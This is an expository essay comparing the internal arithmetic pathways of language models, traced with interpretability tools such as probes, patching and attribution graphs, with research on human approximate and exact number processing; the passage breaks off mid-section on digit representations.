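# Approximate and exact pathways in the arithmetic of language models, and how they fail

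## How a language model adds, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical weights until the network predicts well what comes next in a huge body of writing. They don't program in a procedure for arithmetic, but such models can still add. When asked "What is 36+59?" and told to answer in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, outputs 95 without writing out any steps or using a calculator. When a user then asks how it got the answer, it describes the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens.

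In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's computation for this sum and found a different route, in which one chain of steps estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to describe addition from people's written descriptions, but learning to add through whatever internal steps training happened to produce. In a plain-language account of the work, Anthropic compares the tracing method to a microscope and notes that talking to a model reveals only so much about how it works.

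The split inside the model resembles one that cognitive scientists draw in people, between a rough sense of quantity, which needs no symbols, and exact calculation with digits. The resemblance may be superficial. A fair test is whether what psychologists know about human number sense helps predict where a model's arithmetic breaks. Anyone deciding whether a model is ready for use also needs to know whether a person who understands the mechanism can predict, before release, which unfamiliar sums the model will get wrong. Addition suits both questions because the right answer is always known, and a researcher can generate as many problems as needed and describe each one exactly.

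### Column addition and the order of writing

To add 147 and 255 on paper, a person writes one above the other so that units, tens and hundreds line up. The digits in a column add up to its raw sum, a term that Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, use for the total before any carry comes in. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units, and write rᵢ for the raw sum of column i and cᵢ for the carry that enters it. Nothing enters the units column, so c₀ = 0. The digit to write down, sᵢ, and the carry to pass on are then

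sᵢ = (rᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10  and  cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(rᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

where "mod 10" keeps the remainder after division by ten and the half-brackets round down to a whole number. For 147 + 255 the raw sums, from the right, are 12, 9 and 3. The units give 2 and a carry of 1. The tens give 9 + 1 = 10, so 0 and another carry, and the hundreds give 4. The answer is 402.

People add from right to left because that is the direction carries move, but a language model writes in reading order. For 147 + 255 = 402, it has to write the 4 before the 0 and the 2. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses this sum to show the difficulty. If 255 becomes 252, the answer becomes 399, so changing the last digit of the input changes the first digit of the output.

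When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. A column whose digits sum to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) also notes, so the columns to its right have to be checked. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so with random digits one column in ten is of this kind, and two neighbouring columns both are one time in a hundred. Most sums therefore require very little looking ahead, though a few require a lot. Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to work out because it can exceed 1. With three numbers, it can be 0, 1 or 2.

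### From text to an answer

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Developers split numbers in different ways. GPT-3, from 2020, had tokens for some three-digit strings but not others, with no clear pattern. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits. A model with single-digit tokens receives "147+255=" as eight tokens and writes the answer in three steps. Llama-3 receives four tokens and can write 402 in a single step. The problem of order remains in a different form, because the model has to get all three digits right at once, including the carries.

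Longer numbers need several tokens even then. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any leftover digits at the end (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*). In the sum 8302080 + 3529456, an example from *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), the first number becomes 830, 208 and 0, although a person would group it as 8, 302 and 080. The answer, 11831536, has one more digit, so its groups, 118, 315 and 36, don't line up by place value with those of the numbers being added. This misalignment is relevant to the errors that models make with long numbers.

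Now take "36+59=" in a model with one token per number. There are four positions: 36, the plus sign, 59 and the equals sign. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and this is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each position, which every layer reads and adds to. Layers are the successive stages of processing; Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the step from one layer to the next as

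h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)  and  hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l (the formula leaves out some rescaling). Since each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that the layers have written. That is what allows researchers to ask how much each part contributed.

"Attn" stands for attention, which moves information between positions. The starting vector at the equals sign contains nothing about 36 or 59. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head assigns a weight to each position so far, with the weights adding up to 1, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A head that puts nearly all its weight on 59 could bring the information that the second number ends in 9 to the equals sign.

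"MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, using whatever attention has brought there. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Llama-3-8B that is strongly active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and makes answers in this range slightly more likely. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features, which are directions or learned units in the model's activity that respond to one recognisable property, such as "ends in 6".

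After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the equals sign into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get the probability of a token, the model takes the exponential of its logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If 95 scores 12, 94 scores 10, 85 scores 9, and the rest are negligible, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. If the score of 94 then rises by 3, 94 becomes the most likely token, at 72 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and a correct answer can get the highest score from many small contributions, even if none of them singles it out. For example, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 does little to separate 158 from 157.

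### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity out of the model's internal activity. To find out whether the last digit of a sum is present at the equals sign, they record the residual stream there for several thousand additions, train the probe to predict the digit from these recordings, and test it on sums it was not trained on. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may never read it. Barez and colleagues consider it a mistake to claim that a model uses information on the evidence of a probe alone.

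When both operands are present in the residual stream, an elaborate probe can learn to add them itself, so it may predict the last digit of a sum that the model has not computed. Simple probes reduce this risk. Researchers can also train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

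Researchers have to change a piece of information inside the model and observe the output to learn whether the model uses it. One way to do this is ablation, which switches off part of the model by setting its activity to zero or replacing it with the average over many prompts. If a group of neurons handles numbers that end in 6, ablating it should reduce accuracy on 36 + 59 but not on 34 + 57. A loss of accuracy is evidence that the model needed those neurons. If accuracy doesn't change, the neurons may still have played a role, because models often store the same information in several places.

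Patching replaces the activity of a part with its activity from a different run. Nikankin and colleagues run a model on "21 + 17 =", store the activity of one component, and insert it while the model processes "226 − 68 =". If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more so, the component carried something that helps to decide the answer. Repeating this for every component yields a circuit, a small set of components that does most of the work for a task. They then check the circuit by averaging out everything else and computing

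F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_model − N_none)

Here N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, measured with only the circuit running, with no component running, or with the whole model intact. An F of 1 means that the circuit supports the correct answer as well as the whole model does. To reduce noise, the researchers used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. A high F is therefore evidence about how the model gets sums right, but it doesn't show whether the same components are at fault when the model gets a sum wrong.

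To steer a model, researchers add αv to its residual stream, where v is a chosen direction and α is the strength. They often find v by subtracting the average activity on one group of prompts, such as sums ending in 5, from the average on another, such as sums ending in 8. If adding v changes the model's answer from 95 to 98, the direction influences the last digit. This does not establish the mechanism, because adding v may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. A direction that works on one set of inputs may also fail on another.

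With all of these methods, a researcher must first decide which quantity or component to test. An attribution graph instead starts from the model's answer to one prompt and works backwards. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they compute how strongly each active feature affects each later one and, at the end, each candidate answer. The strength of a link is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to its target, so the links into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. For 36 + 59, the pruned graph includes a chain from "ends in 9" through "6 plus 9"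 and "the sum ends in 5" to 95.

The substitute model copies the original imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show that information about 59 reached the equals sign but not why attention moved it there. Each graph describes only one prompt, such as 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by suppressing features in the original model. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

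### Explaining, detecting and forecasting an error

An input is off-distribution when it differs in kind from those in a model's training or testing. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a small model trained on two-digit sums written in the form 49+07=056. One test keeps the values but adds a leading zero to each number, so this sum would become 049+007=0056. Another uses larger numbers, as in 201+760=0961. A model that fails on 049+007 has trouble with the format, since the values are familiar. It is harder to tell which inputs are off-distribution for commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

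Suppose a model with single-digit tokens outputs 302 for 147 + 255. A researcher can explain the error afterwards by patching in activity from 147 + 265, where the middle column produces a carry without one from the units, and seeing which component restores the 4. A monitoring system might detect the error as it happens, using a probe that reads the carry from the residual stream and raising an alarm when the output digit is inconsistent with it. A researcher can also forecast errors by committing to a prediction of which inputs will fail before anyone has observed the failures. For example, the researcher might predict that the model will get the first digit wrong in a third of the sums whose middle column adds up to 9, and in almost none of the others.

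Explanation is the least demanding of these, because a researcher who already knows the error can choose among several plausible explanations and won't find out that the choice was wrong until new cases come in. Detection requires running the model on the input, so it can protect a user, but a developer can't learn much from it about inputs nobody has tried. Forecasting requires the mechanism found on familiar sums to keep operating on unfamiliar ones, which researchers cannot assume. Barez and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on whether internal changes during training give early warning of new behaviour. Nearly all of that evidence is retrospective, in that researchers identified the warning sign after training and then looked for it in saved copies of the model.

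Anyone with a table of test scores can predict, without examining the model's internals, that it will get longer sums wrong more often. A forecast based on the mechanism has to improve on that prediction, for example by identifying which of two equally long sums the model will get wrong.

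## Approximate and exact number in the human mind

To predict which of two equally long sums a model will get wrong, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one kind of error rather than another. Research on people may provide that reason. Psychologists have measured how imprecise human estimates of number are and have studied patients who can still estimate after losing the ability to calculate.

### The approximate number system

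Someone who glances at two crowds can usually tell which is larger without counting. Psychologists attribute such judgements to the approximate number system, a capacity, shared with many animals, to judge quantity without symbols. Nieder (2025) reports in the review *The Calculating Brain* that newborns can tell 4 items from 12 but not from 8. Five-month-olds can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 1 to 2, six-year-olds 5 to 6, and adults 9 to 10.

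Ratios matter because the system follows Weber's law, which applies to many other kinds of perception too. If I is a magnitude and ΔI is the smallest change in it that a person notices, then

ΔI / I = c

where c is a constant, the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.12 can just tell 50 dots from 56, and 100 from 112.

A common model of these judgements treats each estimate as a random draw from a bell curve. For n items, the curve has its centre at n and a standard deviation of wn, where w is the Weber fraction. A person who compares two sets picks the one with the larger estimate, and the probability of being right is

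P = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. With w = 0.12, the person is right about 75 per cent of the time for 100 against 112, which is roughly what "just tell apart" means. For 20 against 24 the figure is 86 per cent, and for 20 against 28 it is 97. This improvement with a larger gap is the distance effect. For 60 against 64 the figure falls to 65 per cent, although the gap is 4, as it was for 20 against 24. That is the size effect. Doubling both numbers, to 40 against 48, changes nothing, because only the ratio counts.

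Single brain cells show a similar pattern. Nieder reports that some neurons in monkeys fire most strongly for one preferred number of items and more weakly for its neighbours. The range of numbers that excites a neuron widens as its preferred number grows. These neurons' response curves are more regular on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. A logarithmic scale with constant noise and an ordinary scale with noise proportional to the number predict almost the same judgements, so researchers can rarely tell them apart from behaviour alone.

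The noise also limits how accurately a person can do arithmetic with estimates. Suppose someone with w = 0.12 estimates 36 and 59 separately and adds the results. If the two errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.12 × √(36² + 59²), or about 8. The person can then rule out 135 as the answer but can't tell 95 from 94 or 97.

### Exact calculation and the triple-code model

People recognise one, two or three objects exactly at a glance, an ability called subitizing, but they have to count larger sets. In *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) timed healthy adults as they named the number of squares on a screen. Each extra square added about 24 milliseconds to the response time up to three squares, and about 291 milliseconds beyond that.

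To handle large numbers exactly, a person needs symbols and procedures for using them. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen described how these might work with the approximate system. In their triple-code model, the adult brain represents a number in three ways. A visual code holds the string of digits, as in "36", and supports multi-digit written calculation. A verbal code holds number words, along with the counting sequence and the arithmetic tables that children learn by heart. A quantity code holds the approximate size, like a position on a mental number line, and people use it to compare and estimate.

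In this model, different arithmetic operations use different codes. An adult who multiplies 3 by 6 recalls a phrase, "three times six is eighteen", without considering how large the numbers are. Few schools drill subtraction tables, so people solve 9 − 2 partly by manipulating quantities. Addition can use either code. The verbal code depends on language areas in the left side of the brain, while both parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, hold the quantity code.

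Dehaene (2002) describes a patient with damage to the rear half of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When the digits 5 and 6 appeared on the left of the patient's field of view, so that only the right half of the brain received them, the patient could tell that 5 was smaller than 6 but could not read the digits aloud or add them. In the model, the right half has the quantity code but lacks the words, which accounts for this pattern.

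### Patients with opposite losses

In 1991 Dehaene and Cohen described a man with extensive damage to the left half of his brain, who had severe difficulty with language and calculation. Discover's *A Head for Numbers* calls him N. When Dehaene asked him what 2 plus 2 makes, N. answered 3. Dehaene reports that N. couldn't tell whether the answer was 3, 4 or 5, but knew that it had to be smaller than 9. He could also still say which of two numbers was larger. *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, by Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues, describes a similar patient. She did very badly on every task that involved number words, but comparatively well when she had to compare numbers or find the midpoint between two of them.

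In these cases, estimating may survive more damage just because it is easier than calculating. A patient with the opposite loss would count against that explanation, so Lemer and colleagues compared two patients. BRI, a former secretary aged 45, had a dementia that mainly affected language areas in the left hemisphere. LEC, a retired midwife aged 76, had suffered a haemorrhage in the left parietal lobe. Both patients and 31 healthy adults attempted simple problems. Their error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

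| Operation | BRI | LEC | Healthy adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 78 | 6 | 4 |
| Subtraction | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| Addition | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Division | 94 | 33 | 3 |

BRI was far worse at multiplication than at subtraction, while LEC was worse at subtraction. The triple-code model predicts that a patient who loses subtraction will also lose the ability to estimate, and that a patient who loses multiplication will keep it. Lemer and colleagues tested this with single-digit additions, each shown with two possible answers. In the exact version, one answer was right and the other was off by one or two. In the approximate version, both were wrong, one by 1 and the other by nearly 5 on average, and the patient had to choose the closer one. Healthy adults made about the same number of errors in both versions. When the numbers were between 5 and 9, BRI chose wrongly in 32.5 per cent of the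 exact problems (guessing would give 50 per cent) but in only 5 per cent of the approximate ones.

LEC at first refused to do the approximate version, saying she couldn't. When she agreed to try, she worked out each sum exactly and then compared it with the two options. She made few errors but took 1.4 seconds longer than in the exact version. Anyone who can calculate can solve an approximate problem this way, so slowness is a better sign of the deficit than errors. LEC performed at chance on clouds of dots that she didn't have time to count, even when one cloud was twice as large as the other. BRI's error rate on the same clouds was normal.

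All five of BRI's errors in single-digit addition were off by one. When she added pairs of two-digit numbers, she got two out of nine wrong, both times because she left out the carry. Leaving out the carry from the ones column makes the answer ten too small. For 36 + 59, this gives 85 instead of 95, an error of only a little more than one standard deviation under the noise calculated above, so a human estimate often wouldn't catch it.

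Her other errors fit the theory less well. Most of her wrong answers in multiplication were the sum of the two numbers, such as "nine" for 4 × 5, and in 16 of 18 divisions her answer was larger than the number she was dividing. A preserved sense of quantity evidently does not correct every exact answer that is far too large or too small. LEC made no errors in addition, presumably because she remembered whole answers. In one of her division errors, she answered 21 for 14 ÷ 7, which is in the seven times table but much too large.

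Two patients are limited evidence for a theory. LEC also had trouble taking in a whole visual scene, which may have contributed to her failure with dots, though she did badly with digits as well. The location of her injury is also hard to explain with the triple-code model. If both parietal lobes hold the quantity code, damage to the left one alone should have left her able to make usable estimates. Lemer and colleagues suggest that her right parietal lobe may also have stopped working properly, or that people differ in how much they rely on it.

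### Training in two languages

If people store exact sums as words, they should have to translate when a question comes in another language, while estimates should be available in either language. Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and three colleagues tested this in the late 1990s with eight students who spoke Russian and English. The students practised 12 sums of two-digit numbers, written out in words, in one of the languages. Those who practised exact addition chose between the correct sum and a number that was off by ten. Those who practised approximate addition chose between the multiple of ten nearest the sum and another that was 30 away.

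Both groups became much faster. Afterwards, the students with exact training were slower when the same sums appeared in the other language and when they were given new sums of similar size. The students with approximate training were equally fast in both languages, and as fast on new sums as on old ones. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which another eight bilinguals learned to add in base 6 or base 8 and to estimate cube roots and logarithms. Switching from Russian, the students' first language, to English slowed them no more than switching from English to Russian, so a preference for calculating in one's native language does not explain the slowdown.

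These groups were small, with four people in each condition of the first experiment. In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) extended the work in three experiments with Russian–English bilinguals, who learned new operations, new equations, and facts from history and geography, some of which contained numbers. The results were consistent with the earlier ones. They show that knowledge of approximate sums does not depend on the language in which it was learned and extends to numbers of similar size, but not necessarily that the representation itself is imprecise.

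Dehaene, Spelke and their team also recorded brain activity while French students did exact and approximate addition with single digits. The approximate task produced more activity in both parietal lobes, and the exact task produced more in a left frontal area that is also active when people associate words. Electrical recordings showed a difference between the tasks about a fifth of a second after the problem appeared, before the students had seen any answers to choose from. This suggests that the students weren't just computing the same exact sum in both tasks and then choosing an answer differently. But the tasks came in separate blocks, so the students knew in advance which one they were doing and may have prepared differently. Larger numbers in the exact task also brought more parietal activity, so the two networks overlap in use. People seem to rely on quantity when they don't know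 a sum by heart.

### Arithmetic without a counting routine

Everyone in the experiments above had grown up with written numbers. The Mundurukú, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, have words only for the numbers 1 to 5. *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) compared 55 Mundurukú speakers with ten French adults. When the Mundurukú saw five dots, they used their word for 5, which can also mean "a handful", only 28 per cent of the time. They also used it for six to nine dots.

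In one task, participants pointed to the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots. Even the youngest group of Mundurukú was right 70.5 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell as the ratio between the sets approached 1. Fitting a curve to the results gave a Weber fraction of 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. By the formula above, the Mundurukú should be right 77 per cent of the time when comparing 20 dots with 24, and the French 86 per cent. In a second task, participants watched an animation of two sets of dots going into a can and judged whether the total was larger than a third set. The Mundurukú were as accurate as the French. They did well even when both added sets were smaller than the third, so they weren't just comparing one of the added sets with it.

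The exact task was subtraction. Participants saw up to eight dots, watched some of them disappear, and pointed to the number left, which was always 0, 1 or 2. The Mundurukú were nearly perfect when the initial number was below 4, but when it was 8 they were right only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The French participants' accuracy hardly changed with the size of the number. Pica and colleagues reproduced the whole Mundurukú accuracy curve with a model that subtracts one noisy estimate from another and picks the nearest permitted answer. The Mundurukú were using approximate quantities to do an exact task, and their errors grew as Weber's law predicts.

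The Mundurukú had words for 3, 4 and 5 but used them loosely. Pica and colleagues therefore suggest that the important difference may be the lack of a counting routine, in which a person pairs each object with exactly one word in a fixed order. On this account, a person needs both the words and the routine to calculate exactly.

### Checking a sum by its size and parity

Educated adults use shortcuts even when they know how to calculate. They can tell that 12 + 13 is not 95 without adding, because 95 is far too large. When people in experiments judge whether a given sum is correct, they generally reject a wrong answer faster the further it is from the right one.

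Another shortcut uses parity, whether a number is odd or even. The sum of an odd and an even number is odd, and any other pair gives an even sum. In 1984, Krueger and Hallford described how people use this rule to reject wrong sums. This shortcut can spoil an experiment meant to measure exact calculation, so Lemer and colleagues gave the wrong answer the same parity as the right one in 90 per cent of their exact problems. Since wrong answers were off by at most two, most were off by exactly two.

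The sum of 36 and 59 must be odd, so a person can reject 94 even though it is about the right size. They can also reject 135, which is odd, because it is too large. Neither check rules out 97, so the person has to calculate. The two checks use different information, much as the pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. Parity depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, but it eliminates just half of the candidates, whereas knowing the last digit of the sum eliminates nine in ten.

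The likeness is limited because people use these checks to reject an answer someone else proposes, while the model has to produce one. Response times also don't show whether a person does both checks at once or one after the other. LEC's case does suggest that the size check uses the approximate number system, since she was slow specifically on problems where an estimate would have made exact calculation unnecessary.

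### Objections to the number sense

Lyons, Ansari and Beilock (2012), in *Symbolic estrangement*, doubt that people connect number symbols closely with approximate quantities. If the numeral 30 called up the same estimate as thirty dots, comparing a numeral with a set of dots should be no harder than comparing two sets of dots. They found that people did markedly worse on the mixed comparison, whatever the size of the numbers or how far apart they were. Marinova, Sasanguie and Reynvoet (2018), in *Symbolic estrangement or symbolic integration of numerals with quantities*, repeated the test with better controls, in one version combining sound and vision, and also concluded that people represent numerals and approximate quantities separately.

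The evidence from brain imaging is more mixed. *Qualitatively different coding of symbolic and nonsymbolic numbers in the human brain* (Lyons, Ansari and Beilock, 2015) found that the activity patterns for different numerals did not overlap systematically, as one would expect if the brain treated them as separate categories. The pattern for the numeral 6 also had nothing specific in common with the pattern for six dots. Yet overall activity in the parietal region followed the logarithm of the number for both numerals and dots.

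Children's arithmetic is evidence for a closer connection between symbols and approximate number. Gilmore, McCarthy and Spelke (2007) found that children could judge the approximate answers to symbolic addition problems that they couldn't solve exactly. Hyde, Khanum and Spelke (2014) point to parietal regions that respond to both symbols and dots, and to a correlation between the precision of people's estimates and their achievement in mathematics. The correlation is weak support, because many studies have found it to be negligible, especially after allowing for other abilities such as self-control. The children's estimates are stronger evidence. Symbols seem to give access to some sense of size, though perhaps not to the same representation that people use for dots.

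Language models usually receive numbers as text, so evidence from symbols is more relevant to them than evidence from dots. The separation between exact and approximate calculation also appears with symbols. BRI chose the closer answer but often missed the exact one on single-digit additions written in ordinary digits.

A different objection is that the system may not represent number at all. More dots usually cover more area or lie closer together, so a person could be judging area or density instead. *From "sense of number" to "sense of magnitude"* (Leibovich and colleagues, 2017) argues that such continuous magnitudes are more basic than number, and that the evidence no longer supports an innate number sense. *Approximate number sense theory or approximate theory of magnitude?* (Content, Vande Velde and Adriano, 2017) replies that this account of the evidence is incomplete and the alternative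 too vague to be useful. Another reply, *Right idea, wrong magnitude system* (2017), argues that infants already represent number independently of other magnitudes, but that number remains closely linked to them throughout life.

The Mundurukú data fit this intermediate view. Pica and colleagues matched some pairs of dot sets on properties such as dot size and others on properties such as total brightness. Accuracy was 88 per cent on the first group of pairs and 76 per cent on the second, so visual cues influenced the judgements but did not fully account for them. Even if Leibovich and colleagues are right, errors should still grow with size, because Weber's law also holds for magnitudes other than number.

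More recent research has weakened the case for the verbal part of the triple-code model. In 2004, Pica and colleagues already acknowledged that some patients could calculate exactly despite severe language problems. Nieder concludes that the brain processes mathematics and language mainly independently, and that arithmetic draws on separable kinds of knowledge, such as remembered facts and step-by-step procedures. He still distinguishes approximate quantities from learned symbols, but describes them as interconnected. It is therefore safer to call exact calculation symbolic than verbal.

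### Four predictions

The human evidence suggests four predictions for any system that combines a rough estimate with exact calculation. These are inferences from studies of people, and the psychologists did not apply them to machines.

1. **Size.** The noise in the estimate should grow in proportion to the number. If estimates of sums near 100 are typically off by 2, those near 1,000 should be off by about 20. The amount of noise need not be human. Someone who estimated 36 + 59 with the human noise above, and also knew that the sum ended in 5, would settle on 95 less than half the time, because 85 and 105 are so close. A model that adds reliably in this way needs a finer estimate, but researchers can still test whether its precision declines as Weber's law requires.

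2. **Separability.** Each route should survive damage to the other. BRI and N. kept the estimate after losing much of their exact arithmetic, and LEC kept exact addition without a usable estimate. In a model, ablating the features that carry the size of the sum should leave the last digit correct, and ablating those for the last digit should leave the size roughly correct.

3. **Error type.** A system that loses its exact route should produce near misses, such as 93 or 96 for 36 + 59. One that loses its estimate should produce answers of the wrong size, such as 45 or 135. The human evidence for near misses comes from addition, and BRI's multiplication shows that they are not guaranteed. Evidence for answers of the wrong size is thinner, because people like LEC can recall a complete sum without an estimate. The prediction is more plausible for a system whose exact route supplies only the last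 digit.

4. **Notation.** Estimates should carry over from one notation to another better than exact facts do. The bilingual students showed this for languages. Barth and colleagues (2005), in *Abstract number and arithmetic in preschool children*, found that young children could add approximately even when one quantity was a set of dots and the other a series of sounds, although they showed no relevant knowledge on symbolic versions of the sums. The difficulty adults have in comparing numerals with dots counts against a completely shared estimate. For a model that has learned sums mostly in digits, the prediction is that "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" will more often produce a wrong last digit than an answer of the wrong size.

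## How models encode the size and the digits of a number

Finding out whether a model's estimates become less precise as numbers grow requires knowing how the model represents numbers. In a model with one token per number, nothing in the tokens for 36 and 46 indicates that 46 is larger or that both numbers end in 6. Training has to put this information into the vectors that represent the tokens, and researchers have disagreed about the form it takes.

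### A line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98 per cent. All three models have a single token for each number and answer.

They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In other words, part of the vector repeats every two numbers, another part every five, and another every ten. The researchers also found a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie in order on a nearly straight line. They combined these observations in one formula:

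h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the token for the number a, B(a) is a list of nine values, and C is a matrix of fitted coefficients that turns B(a) into a vector with thousands of entries. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle. With a period of 10, the point goes round once every ten numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. This formula has one line and four circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix. They included the period of 100 because that wave was strong in the data and people write numbers in base 10.

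The values for 36, 46 and 37 are as follows. Each circle has its cosine first and then its sine.

| Part of B(a) | 36 | 46 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 36 | 46 | 37 |
| Period 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Period 5 | 0.31, 0.95 | 0.31, 0.95 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Period 10 | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Period 100 | −0.64, 0.77 | −0.97, 0.25 | −0.68, 0.73 |

The numbers 36 and 46 have the same position on the three small circles, because both are even, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and end in 6. They differ only in the linear term and on the circle with period 100, where they are 36 degrees apart. The numbers 36 and 37 are close together on the line and the large circle but far apart on the small circles.

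The small circles therefore encode the last digit, and the line and the large circle encode the size. These encodings are partly redundant, because the circles with periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 must end in 6. The large circle alone could identify any number below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small disturbance could turn 36 into 37. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10.

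### Whether the model uses the helix

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector at that number's token with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual vector for the right number. Using the four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and using a general-purpose summary of the vectors with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13.

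A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the result isn't due only to the formula's flexibility. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20 per cent. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole vector. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses something very like the helix to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it adds by rotating the helix's circles, which is known as the Clock algorithm.

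The helix only partly describes how these models represent numbers. It did worse than the general-purpose summary when GPT-J had to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, multiply by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0 for x, so the vectors must contain further structure that these tasks use. The straight line also breaks abruptly at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. For Llama-3.1-8B, a helix is a good fit for the numbers being added but a worse fit for their sum.

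Adding with the line alone is unreliable, which may explain why a model also needs circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, added the positions of the two numbers, and took the nearest number as the answer. The fit was excellent, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Yet for sums below 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

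A rough calculation shows why the line can't reliably give exact sums without the digits. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each position. If the errors are independent, the sum of two positions is off by about 2.2, and rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the right answer about 18 per cent of the time. If the model also has the last digit of the sum, then for 36 + 59 it only has to choose between 85, 95 and 105, and it would choose correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Human estimates are less precise than the line and would be off by about 8 for this sum.

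### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. They had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the last. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to output 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, whereas adding with noisy estimates would make 831 or 834 more likely.

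This led Levy and Geva to suspect that the model stores each digit separately. They trained probes to predict, for each digit t of a number written in base b, the point

( cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b) )

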